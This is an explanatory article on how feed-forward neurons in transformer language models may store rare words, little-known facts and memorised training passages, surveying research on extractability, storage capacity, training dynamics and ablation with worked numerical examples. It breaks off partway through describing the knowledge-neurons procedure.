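# Feed-forward neurons that store rare or memorised content in language models

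## What feed-forward neurons do and what counts as memorised

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts its numerical weights on a very large body of text until the predictions improve. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar, stock phrases and facts that thousands of documents repeat. Models also learn some specific content, which lets them continue certain training passages word for word and answer questions about people whom only one or two documents mention. A model generates text without access to those documents, so its weights must hold this content in some form.

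Research on rare and memorised content tries to identify the weights that store it. Much of this research focuses on the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical model's weights and consist of thousands of small units called neurons. If a few neurons carried a given passage or fact, engineers could remove it without retraining the model. That would help with copyright claims and privacy requests. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for making models forget, uses the motivating example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget the information. Researchers disagree about whether feed-forward layers are the right place to look. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes two competing hypotheses, one that places knowledge in the feed-forward layers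 and one that gives the larger role to attention, the other main component.

### Inside a transformer block

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a list of *d* numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each token position keeps one vector, called the residual stream, from the first block to the last, and every layer adds its output to it.

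A block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of Burkina Faso is", it can bring information about the country to the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, then processes each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, describe the block as two additions to the residual stream *x*:

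x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FF(x′)

After the last block, the model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that word's vector, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Inside the feed-forward layer, each neuron *i* has input weights kᵢ, which detect a pattern in the incoming vector, and an output vector vᵢ, which the neuron writes to the residual stream when it is active. Writing *x* for the layer's input and leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is a sum over its *m* neurons:

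FF(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The number aᵢ is the neuron's activation. In the plain form of the layer, f is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Most recent models, the Llama family among them, use a gated form called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has a second set of input weights gᵢ:

aᵢ = (x · kᵢ) × SiLU(x · gᵢ), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

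The layer's output is still the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector. But a gated activation can be negative, unlike a ReLU activation, which matters for anyone who wants to interpret or edit a neuron. If x · k is −2 and x · g is 3, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its output vector. The same gated neuron can therefore promote a word on one input and suppress it on another.

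A layer of three plain neurons and a residual stream of two numbers are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the vector at the token "is" equals x = (2, 1).

| Neuron | Input weights k | x · k | Activation | Output vector v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −2) | −2 | 0 | (−1, 1) |

Only neuron 1 is active, so the layer's output is 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3), and the residual stream becomes (2, 4). Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with the vectors (0, 1) for "Ouagadougou", (1, 0) for "the" and (0.5, 0) for "Paris". Before the layer, their scores are 1, 2 and 1, and "Ouagadougou" has a probability of 21%. The neuron raises the score of "Ouagadougou" to 4 and its probability to 84%, while the other two scores stay the same.

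Ablation is the standard way to test for such an effect. The experimenter replaces a component's activation or weights with zero, or with an average, and measures how the model's output changes. Setting neuron 1 to zero here returns the probability of "Ouagadougou" to 21%. If the neuron's average activation over ordinary text were 0.1, setting it to that average would give 23%. The two results are close here, but they can differ more for a neuron whose activation is far from zero on most text, because zero is then an unusual value for the rest of the network to receive.

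### The key-value reading and its evidence

The idea that such neurons store content goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated each neuron's input weights as a key and its output vector as the value that the key retrieves. The sum above is mathematically almost the same as an earlier design called a neural memory, which differs only in rescaling the activations to add up to one. They also gave the parameter count behind the interest in these layers. When *m* equals 4*d*, a feed-forward layer has 8*d*² weights and an attention layer has 4*d*².

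To test the keys, they took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text, and sampled ten neurons from every layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, more patterns concerned meaning, such as text about television programmes.

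The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked how often the word that a neuron's output vector favours most is also the word that follows the neuron's strongest trigger in the training data. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers, and the match rate rose to 3.5% in later layers. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but the great majority of neurons do not simply detect a pattern and favour the word that follows it.

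They then looked at whole layers on 4,000 new sentence beginnings. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from that of every single neuron in it. Where a neuron's top-ranked word did match its layer's, the word to be predicted was a very common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input was shorter than five tokens in 43%. The researchers suggested that individual neurons may cache very common patterns. Later work cites the paper in support of neurons for rare content, but its best evidence for storage in a single neuron concerns common content.

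A follow-up by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, put more emphasis on how the neurons' contributions add up. Each neuron makes a small update that promotes certain words, often with a recognisable theme, and the sum of these updates produces the prediction. Jaiswal and colleagues object to how the keys were labelled. By the middle of the network, the residual stream mixes information from many positions and layers, so a neuron there responds to that mixture, and the human label describes only the texts that happened to produce it.

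Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, used newer tools to test how interpretable these neurons are. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent a model's activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one automatic test, a language model summarises when a unit is active and then predicts its activity on new text. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, ordinary neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78, but a model with random weights also reached 0.68. In a human check, one annotator read ten texts for each unit and found no clear pattern in 36 of 50 sampled neurons and 35 of 50 autoencoder features. The title therefore compares the neurons with a method that also did poorly in the human check. The 2020 result of 160 out of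 160 was probably higher partly because it required a pattern in only three of 25 texts. The two studies also used different models, and a single annotator is weak evidence for either number.

Superposition is probably one reason so many neurons are hard to label. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in representing several. For example, with two neurons as axes, a network can represent three features as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the first neuron takes part in all three. Each feature interferes slightly with the other two, but this does little harm if they seldom occur together. Jia and colleagues report a related hypothesis by Zhong and colleagues, that the imprecise matching of ReLU layers makes a network more likely to store unrelated facts under the same key.

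Suppose a line of program code produces the vector (−1, 3) in the toy layer, giving neuron 1 an activation of 2. Ablating the neuron removes the boost to "Ouagadougou" and also disturbs whatever it was contributing to the code.

### Rare words, long-tail facts and memorised passages

Researchers study three kinds of content and often use "memorisation" for all three, but results for one kind do not carry over to the others.

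A rare word is a word or token that occurs only a few times in the training data, regardless of which sentences it appears in. The model has to learn when to predict it.

A long-tail fact is one that very few training documents state. It has no fixed wording, and a model that encodes it should favour the right answer under several phrasings of the question. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) separates facts that occur in only one Wikipedia article from those that occur in several.

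A memorised passage is training text that the model continues word for word, or nearly so, when given its beginning. The passage need not be rare. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the passages reproduced by the Pythia models, a family of open research models, into three groups. Recited passages occur more than five times in the training data, and those in natural language are largely website boilerplate, liturgy and software licences. Recollected passages occur at most five times. Reconstructed passages, such as counting patterns, follow a rule that would let a model complete them even if they had never appeared in training.

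A memorised passage, such as a software licence, can consist of ordinary words that the model has met thousands of times. Prashanth and colleagues found that a model is less likely to recollect a seldom-seen passage if it contains rare words. An experimenter can also mistake a neuron that promotes a rare word for one that stores a passage. If a memorised passage contains "Ouagadougou" once, ablating a neuron that promotes this word in all contexts will break the word-for-word continuation at that point, even though the rest of the passage is intact.

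### Measuring what a model has memorised

Memorisation of passages is usually measured by extractability. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if a string *p* of length *k* comes directly before *s* in the training data, and the model produces *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces "555-6789" when prompted with "My phone number is", the number is extractable with four words of context. Prashanth and colleagues use *k* = 32 and require the next 32 tokens to match exactly. Other lengths are common, and *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) lists earlier work with prompts of 50 to 500 tokens and continuations of 50.

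Greedy decoding makes this a yes-or-no test, and a single token can change the result. Suppose a model gives 31 tokens of a 32-token continuation a probability of 0.99 each, and gives the remaining token 0.45 and a rival 0.55. Greedy decoding picks the rival, so the passage counts as not extractable. A user who samples from the model's probabilities would still get the exact passage about one time in three, since 0.99³¹ × 0.45 is 0.33. Probabilistic extraction reports this probability instead of a yes or no. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) cites evidence that greedy tests greatly underestimate memorisation, although the 2022 paper had reported that the choice of decoding made no significant difference to its results. The newer finding is the safer one to assume when testing an edit, because an edit that lowers one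 token from 0.99 to 0.45 would pass a greedy test even though sampling could still produce the passage.

The opposite error is to count predictable text as memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given a 50-token prompt, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it should not have seen in training. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to be in the training data. A 32-token match falls between these lengths, so it is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a 10-token match, but measuring how strong requires a comparison with unseen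 text.

The same researchers also distinguish memorised text from text that can be extracted in practice. Llama 3.1 70B assigned passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it assigned to any of the unseen prose in a later book by the same author. Passages covering only 12.3% of the novel would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore use "extractable memorisation" only for text that is more probable than matched unseen text and would appear within a realistic number of attempts.

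Loss is a finer measure. It is the average, over the tokens of a passage, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A model may have low loss on a passage because it memorised the passage or because anyone could guess the text. Researchers therefore compare the passage with held-out text, which is similar text that was not in the training data. If the model gives each of the passage's tokens a probability of 0.9 and each held-out token 0.1, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and the gap is evidence of memorisation. Text can have low loss without being extractable. The 32-token continuation above has a loss of only 0.035 even though greedy decoding fails on it, which is a good reason to report both measures after an edit. For heavily duplicated text, Prashanth and colleagues found that perplexity,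 the exponential of loss, no longer separates the sequences a model memorises from those it does not.

Facts need a measure that does not depend on exact wording. Maini and colleagues built theirs around 200 invented authors, so that they controlled everything a model could have read about them. For the question of what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, the training answer is a full sentence naming historical fiction. The test uses a paraphrase of that sentence and five wrong answers in the same format, one of which names romance. With p(a) for the probability of an answer *a* given the question, raised to the power of one over its length in tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage, the truth ratio is:

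R = (average of p over the wrong answers) / p(paraphrased right answer)

Suppose the paraphrase has eight tokens and a total probability of 0.0168, the eighth root of which is 0.6. If the values for the five wrong answers are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, their average is 0.12 and R is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. The value for the true answer is then five times the average for the wrong ones. If an edit brings both to 0.2, R rises to 1 and the model no longer prefers the true answer. The test uses a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the data, so testing on that sentence would partly measure memorisation of its wording.

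Low R thus means that the model still encodes the fact. But Maini and colleagues reverse the scale, using max(0, 1 − R), when they score facts that a model should keep, so readers have to check the direction in each paper. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, the truth ratio for facts from a single article largely falls to 0 when the researchers switch off that article's sink neurons, which training had activated only for certain sources. A score of 0 there means that the model has lost the fact, which fits the reversed scale.

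A model that never saw the fact may prefer one answer for other reasons, so R = 1 is not automatically the target. The benchmark instead compares the whole distribution of truth ratios with that of a model trained without the material. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that the result depends heavily on whether the tester uses the original or the paraphrased answer. Even so, the ratio detects knowledge that plain questioning misses. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning*, a framework for testing unlearning methods, that models often fail to state facts that their weights still encode. They cite a case in which rewording the input raised scores on supposedly forgotten material tenfold.

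### Three meanings of "localised"

Localisation means finding a small part of a model that carries a given behaviour, causes it, or can be edited to change it. These are different findings, and much of the disagreement over whether knowledge is localised comes from treating them as one.

Content is localised in the representational sense if an observer can read it from a few units, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations. In the toy layer, the activation of neuron 1 alone might reveal whether the prompt concerns Burkina Faso. Content is localised in the causal sense if intervening on a few units, for instance by ablation, changes the behaviour in a specific way and leaves the model otherwise working. It is localised in the editable sense if a change to a small set of weights alters the content, holds up when the question is reworded, and has good locality,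 meaning that it leaves all other behaviour unchanged.

A successful probe does not establish a cause, because later layers may not use the information it detects, and the same information may be present in many other places. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients use the model's gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output, but the candidate neurons they identify still need to be tested by intervention. A probe restricted to a few neurons could also miss a causal variable. Researchers have found causal variables that are compact as directions in activation space but spread over many neurons, as expected under superposition.

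Hase and colleagues found that a causal method for marking which layers were important for a fact was almost no help in choosing where to edit it. They compared the layers the method had marked with the layers where rewriting the fact worked best. The toy layer shows how this mismatch can happen. Suppose we leave neuron 1 as it is and change neuron 2 so that its input weights are (0, 1) and its output vector is (0, −3). On the same prompt, neuron 2 now has an activation of 1 and adds (0, −3), which exactly cancels the (0, 3) from neuron 1. The probability of "Ouagadougou" drops back to 21%. Judged by the output, the edit has worked, but neuron 1 still promotes the word, and ablating neuron 2 would raise the word's probability again.

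The link between reading and editing is the least studied. Different phrasings of one fact can point to different sets of informative neurons, so editing the neurons found with one phrasing may leave the model able to recall the fact under another. Anyone making a claim in any of the three senses also needs to report how many neurons it involves, out of how many, and how much better they do than an equally large set from elsewhere in the model. The comparison is needed because ablating enough neurons will damage the model's recall of any passage, along with everything else it does.

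## Which content is likely to get neurons of its own

Searching for the neurons behind a passage takes work and nearly always returns some set of neurons, so it helps to judge beforehand whether a model is likely to store the content separately from its general ability. There is a good theoretical reason for models to memorise rare content, but it doesn't explain why they would store that content separately.

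### Why accurate learning requires some memorisation

The standard argument, from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each input. Natural data fall into many small subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles, and a few of these combinations are common while most are rare. Many subpopulations will therefore contribute exactly one example to a dataset. If the label of such an example can't be inferred from the rest of the data, the classifier can only get it right by memorising the example.

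A memorised label will probably help with later examples if its subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/*n*, but it is nearly useless if the subpopulation is far rarer. A learning algorithm given only one example cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to memorise both or lose accuracy on the more frequent subpopulations.

Feldman defines the memorisation of example *i* as a difference between two probabilities:

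mem(i) = P(correct label | trained on all the data) − P(correct label | trained without example i)

An example that the model labels correctly 95% of the time when trained on it, and 10% of the time otherwise, scores 0.85. The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much error results from not memorising. In its simplest form, the expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ for each one-off example that the model gets wrong, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once in the data. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*) and *n* = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, each one missed adds about 0.47/*n* to the expected error, and a learner that does not fit them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best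 possible. Missing an example known to come from the rarest subpopulation would add only 0.09/*n*.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first empirical test of this theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. This argument fits long-tail facts better than memorised passages, because a fact can help answer many future questions, while the exact wording of a paragraph helps only if the paragraph comes up again. The argument also does not address where in the network the examples are stored. A network could memorise every one-off example through tiny changes to all of its weights.

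### How much room a passage takes up

Published estimates of storage capacity allow a rough calculation of how many neurons a short passage would need. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random text has no patterns to generalise from, so any information a model stores about it is memorised. Each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

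In a model with a width of 1,024 and plain feed-forward layers, each neuron has 1,024 input weights and 1,024 output weights, or 2,048 parameters. At 3.6 bits each, these can store about 7,400 bits, enough for ten random sequences. Natural text needs fewer bits because the model can already predict part of it. If a model that had never seen a 64-token passage gave each correct token a probability of 0.1, the passage would carry 3.3 bits per token, or 213 bits in all.

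Other experiments give lower capacities. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Adding seven tokens of junk text for every useful one cut the capacity at 100 appearances by a factor of 20. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels.

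| Capacity figure | Bits per parameter | Neurons for a random sequence (704 bits) | Neurons for a natural passage (213 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures with junk text | 0.05 | 6.9 | 2.1 |

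The answer ranges from a small fraction of one neuron to about seven. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the literature as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but that range leaves out the conditions in the last row, which are the closest to rare content in messy data.

There may also be no such constant. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) tuned and trained tiny transformers much more thoroughly than earlier studies had, on up to 49,920 random facts. The width a one-layer model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew far faster than the parameter count. Their parameter count leaves out the table of token vectors, which also grew with the number of facts, and their models only had to produce one token from two. The result still suggests that the linear figures partly reflect limited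 training.

These neuron counts are averages over a whole model and do not show where anything is stored. The average would be the same whether seven neurons' worth of information sat in seven neurons or was spread over all 98,304 neurons of a 24-layer model of this width. The information also need not be in the feed-forward layers, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without them came close to storing 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Having room for 704 bits is also not the same as being able to recite them. A neuron adds multiples of a single output vector, so it could produce 64 different words only if other parts of the model turned that vector into the right word at each position.

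Most text is unlikely to get neurons of its own. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough deduplicated natural text, the models correctly continued training passages no more often than unseen ones. A paragraph of ordinary prose that occurs once in a very large dataset probably leaves no trace specific enough to find.

### Ordinary stories and random strings

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared two kinds of memorised content. They trained a 24-layer model with 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version of the data, 100 ordinary stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, they attached canaries to the repeated stories. Canaries are artificial, atypical strings planted in training data to test memorisation, and these were random sequences of tokens. Both versions also contained 20,000 stories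 that appeared once, for a total of about 16 million training tokens.

After training, they looked for the responsible neurons using pruning, which trains a mask to find neurons whose removal disrupts the memorised text, and integrated gradients, an attribution method. They set the highest-ranked neurons in every layer to zero, varying the share, and recorded how much the loss rose on the repeated text and on unseen stories.

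With both methods, removing ordinary stories damaged the model more than removing canaries did. The difference was largest for integrated gradients, which removed canaries very effectively with little damage but removed the stories poorly. Pruning removed neither well. How cleanly canaries can be removed therefore depends on the method as well as the content.

The stories are entangled, meaning that the model uses the same components for memorised content and general language ability. This is more likely to be because a story reuses what the model has learned from other stories than because the model lacked space. During training, the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on unseen ones fell together. Even at a generous 16 bits per token, the whole training run contained about 256 million bits, while 3.6 bits per parameter would give this model room for 1.2 billion. The test may exaggerate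 the entanglement somewhat, since the unseen text was also TinyStories. Damage to the model's performance on program code or legal prose might have been smaller.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) reached a similar view by continuing to train Pythia models with inserted sequences. They found that the models needed a fair amount of repetition to memorise a sequence, and that reciting it relied on distributed internal states and general language ability.

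A password or serial number is thus a better candidate for separate storage than a news paragraph, provided that the model has learned to recall it. In fine-tuning experiments with canaries, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026, *Unmasking the Secret Code*) found that repetition does not guarantee recall. When the training input already contained the secret, models could copy it from there but sometimes failed to recall it without that input, even after extensive repetition. Recall could become reliable when training required the model to predict the secret from its surroundings. Measured memorisation also depended on when a canary appeared in training and on the other canaries in the data. A removal method evaluated only on canaries is therefore likely to do worse on natural text.

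### Why training may prefer shared directions

Ghosal and colleagues also prove a theorem about why natural text might become entangled. It concerns a much simpler system than a transformer: a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, with no activation function. Write W for the product W₂W₁. The theorem assumes the following:

- The network learns by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the squared error. W₂ starts at zero, and W₁ starts as a scaled matrix with orthonormal rows.
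- The input features split into a semantic part and a noise part. The memorised passage's noise part, *n*, has length 1 and is at right angles to the noise parts of all other examples, so it identifies the passage uniquely.
- The smallest set of weights that fits all the other examples, W\*, uses only the semantic part. It has at least three directions, all of them weak (the exact condition is an upper limit on its singular values).
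- Memorising the passage requires a change Δ in the output that is longer than 1 and at right angles to every output that W\* can produce.
- The network can fit the passage either through the noise part or by shifting the semantic directions.

The separate solution, W\* + Δnᵀ, would let an engineer erase the passage by deleting the second term, without changing any other prediction. Gradient flow from this starting point doesn't reach that solution. Varre and colleagues showed earlier that it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and the separate solution has a larger sum.

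Suppose Δ has length 2 and W\* has three directions, each of strength 0.1. The separate solution adds one new direction of strength 2, which increases the sum of squares by 4. The entangled solution adds 0.5 to each of the three existing directions and creates a new one of strength 0.5, which increases the sum by 3 × (0.6² − 0.1²) + 0.5² = 1.3. Gradient flow does not end at the separate solution because one large change increases the sum of squares more than several small ones.

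The proof depends heavily on the last assumption, that an entangled solution of this shape fits all the data, and then compares costs. It rules out only complete separation, and doesn't show how much sharing to expect or prove that canaries would separate. The theorem is best read as a plausible explanation of the TinyStories result. The researchers concluded that separation has to be built in during training, and then tested sink neurons, which switch on only for certain sequences.

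### What later training does to a memorised passage

Real training data contain some passages thousands of times and others once. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked both kinds through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 32 "recited" passages, which occur more than five times in the training data, and 32 "recollected" passages, which occur at most five times. As controls, they added 32 passages from each frequency range that the final model does not continue word for word.

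Every training step moves the weights and so changes the loss on any given passage. The researchers split that change exactly into contributions from each training sequence in the batch, from the optimiser's momentum, and from weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity measures how much the passage's loss changes when the weights move. Update size is how far this contribution moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest. It is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the update makes the passage less likely.

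For example, suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 2 and every update has a size of 0.01. If an update on the passage itself has an alignment of 0.35, the loss on the passage falls by 0.007. If each later update on other text has an alignment of −0.01, the loss rises by 0.0002 per step, and the gain is gone after 35 steps. If those later updates had an alignment of 0, the gain would last.

In Pythia-1B, recited passages had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with their own updates for most of training, recollected passages about 0.25, and the controls about 0.18. From about step 256, updates from the rest of the data worked against the recited passages, and this effect grew until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against them. For recollected passages, the average alignment with other data stayed near zero. On this account, recited passages need repetition because training keeps overwriting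 them, while recollected passages remain memorised after only a few occurrences because other updates interfere little.

Rare content can still be overwritten. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how rare facts produce weak updates that are frequently overwritten by those from common data. Both accounts can be true, because Eichin and colleagues chose their recollected passages from those the final model could still produce, which excluded rare passages that other training had erased. The controls, which the model had not memorised, also had an alignment near zero with other data, so a lack of disturbance cannot by itself explain why the model remembers a passage.

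The loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000 the model already ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost double the rate for the controls. A linear classifier that used a passage's loss and the alignment measures at that step predicted which of the 128 passages the final model would memorise with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% using loss alone. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%. The classifier is the most practical tool here for judging content in advance, but it requires access to training checkpoints and predicts only whether the model will memorise a passage, not whether the model will store it separately.

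Other studies place memorisation at a different time. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on artificial grammars and found that they generalised first and memorised late. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised until they reached capacity and only then generalised. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Wang and colleagues counted memorisation only where a model predicted a training sequence better than the grammar alone would allow, whereas the controls show that some of the tokens Pythia got right early were predictable without memorisation. Wang and colleagues also trained their models on small datasets for up to a million steps, far longer than needed to learn the grammar.

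### Where the influence lies and what ablation removes

Eichin and colleagues also split the measurements by layer. The effect was spread across the model, but memorised passages aligned with their own updates most strongly in the lower layers. Among layer types, feed-forward layers showed the strongest alignment, about twice that of the controls. Recited passages were overwritten mainly in the lowest four layers, where they were also most sensitive to changes in the weights.

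To test for a causal role, the researchers added up each weight's influence on the 64 memorised passages and set the most influential weights to zero. They left out the input embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, because ablating those damaged the whole model. In Pythia-1B, with influences measured only up to step 2,000, zeroing 0.02% of the weights stopped nearly all the word-for-word continuations. With influences from later in training, zeroing 0.002% (at most 20,000 weights) was enough. In the smaller ablations, the loss on control passages changed by less than 0.1.

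Most of these weights were in attention layers, even though the feed-forward layers had shown the strongest alignment. Zeroing a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in the first layer left only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage intact out of 64, and the loss on controls rose by about 0.25. This worked in models with up to 1 billion parameters but not in those with 1.4 billion or more.

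The head in the first layer probably performs a step needed to recite any of the 64 unrelated passages, rather than storing them all, and the researchers themselves suggest a shared mechanism. The 0.002% of weights may also support a shared step, because the researchers selected and tested them on all 64 passages at once. A better test of separate storage would be to select weights for one passage, edit them, and check whether the model can still recite the other 63. The word-for-word test is also fragile, since a single changed token counts as a failure. The researchers could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the continuations that an earlier study had listed for the unedited models, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

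The study has other limits. The public Pythia checkpoints lack the optimiser's internal state, so the researchers simulated one update per checkpoint, left out momentum and estimated how the optimiser would have rescaled each weight's update. Their results describe how a passage would have changed the model at each checkpoint, not how its actual occurrences changed it. The results cover only word-for-word memorisation in one model family, and the largest model used in the ablations has 2.8 billion parameters.

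### Undisturbed content can still share neurons

Eichin and colleagues describe recollected passages as lying in a part of the parameter space that is, on average, at right angles to the influence of other training data. This does not imply that the passages have neurons of their own.

Training on common text can leave a word's score on a rare passage unchanged even when the same neurons contribute to the score on both texts. For example, two gated neurons might affect the score of one word, with output weights of 3 and 1. On common text both activations are 1, so together they add 3 + 1 = 4 to the score. On a rare passage the activations are 1 and −1, so they add 3 − 1 = 2. If training on common text raises both output weights by 0.5, the neurons' contribution on common text rises to 5, but on the rare passage it stays at 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. With the original weights, ablating the first neuron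 lowers both scores by 3.

One would also expect low alignment by default, because two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. The measured value is also a sum over the whole model, so a harmful effect in one layer can cancel a helpful one in another.

Separate neurons would protect a passage from being overwritten. If a ReLU neuron is active on that passage only, other texts produce no gradient for its weights, so only the optimiser's momentum and weight decay can still change them. However, a passage that resists overwriting does not necessarily have neurons of its own.

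In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give a real example of memorised content and more widely used content lying in different weight directions. They measured how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. A single memorised passage has sharply curved directions, but these differ between passages, so they look mostly flat when curvature is averaged over much text. Directions that many texts use stay curved in the average. When they removed the directions that were flattest on average from the feed-forward weights in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, exact recitation of a set of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Scores on logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of their original level.

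Each of these directions is a weighted combination of many neurons, and Merullo and colleagues conclude that memorisation is probably highly distributed. The directions are also used for other tasks. Removing them cut scores on mathematics to between 66% and 74% of the original level, and recall of facts without a source text to between 74% and 86%. Recall fell most for rarer facts. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on a country's largest city barely changed. Rare facts therefore seem to rely more than common ones on narrowly used directions, which they share with arithmetic.

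## Finding neurons for rare words and little-known facts

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons instead of weight directions, starting from a fact, from rare words as a group, or from the name of a person or place. All three approaches find small sets of neurons that affect the model's output, but none has yet shown that a rare fact has its own dedicated neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

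The best-known procedure comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. The version they used has 12 feed-forward layers with 3,072 neurons each. Their test set, ParaRel, contains 27,738 facts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", with an average of 8.6 phrasings for each type of fact. For each fact, the procedure is:

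1. Take several phrasings of the fact, each with a blank in place of the answer.
2. For each phrasing, score every neuron with integrated gradients.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score for that phrasing.
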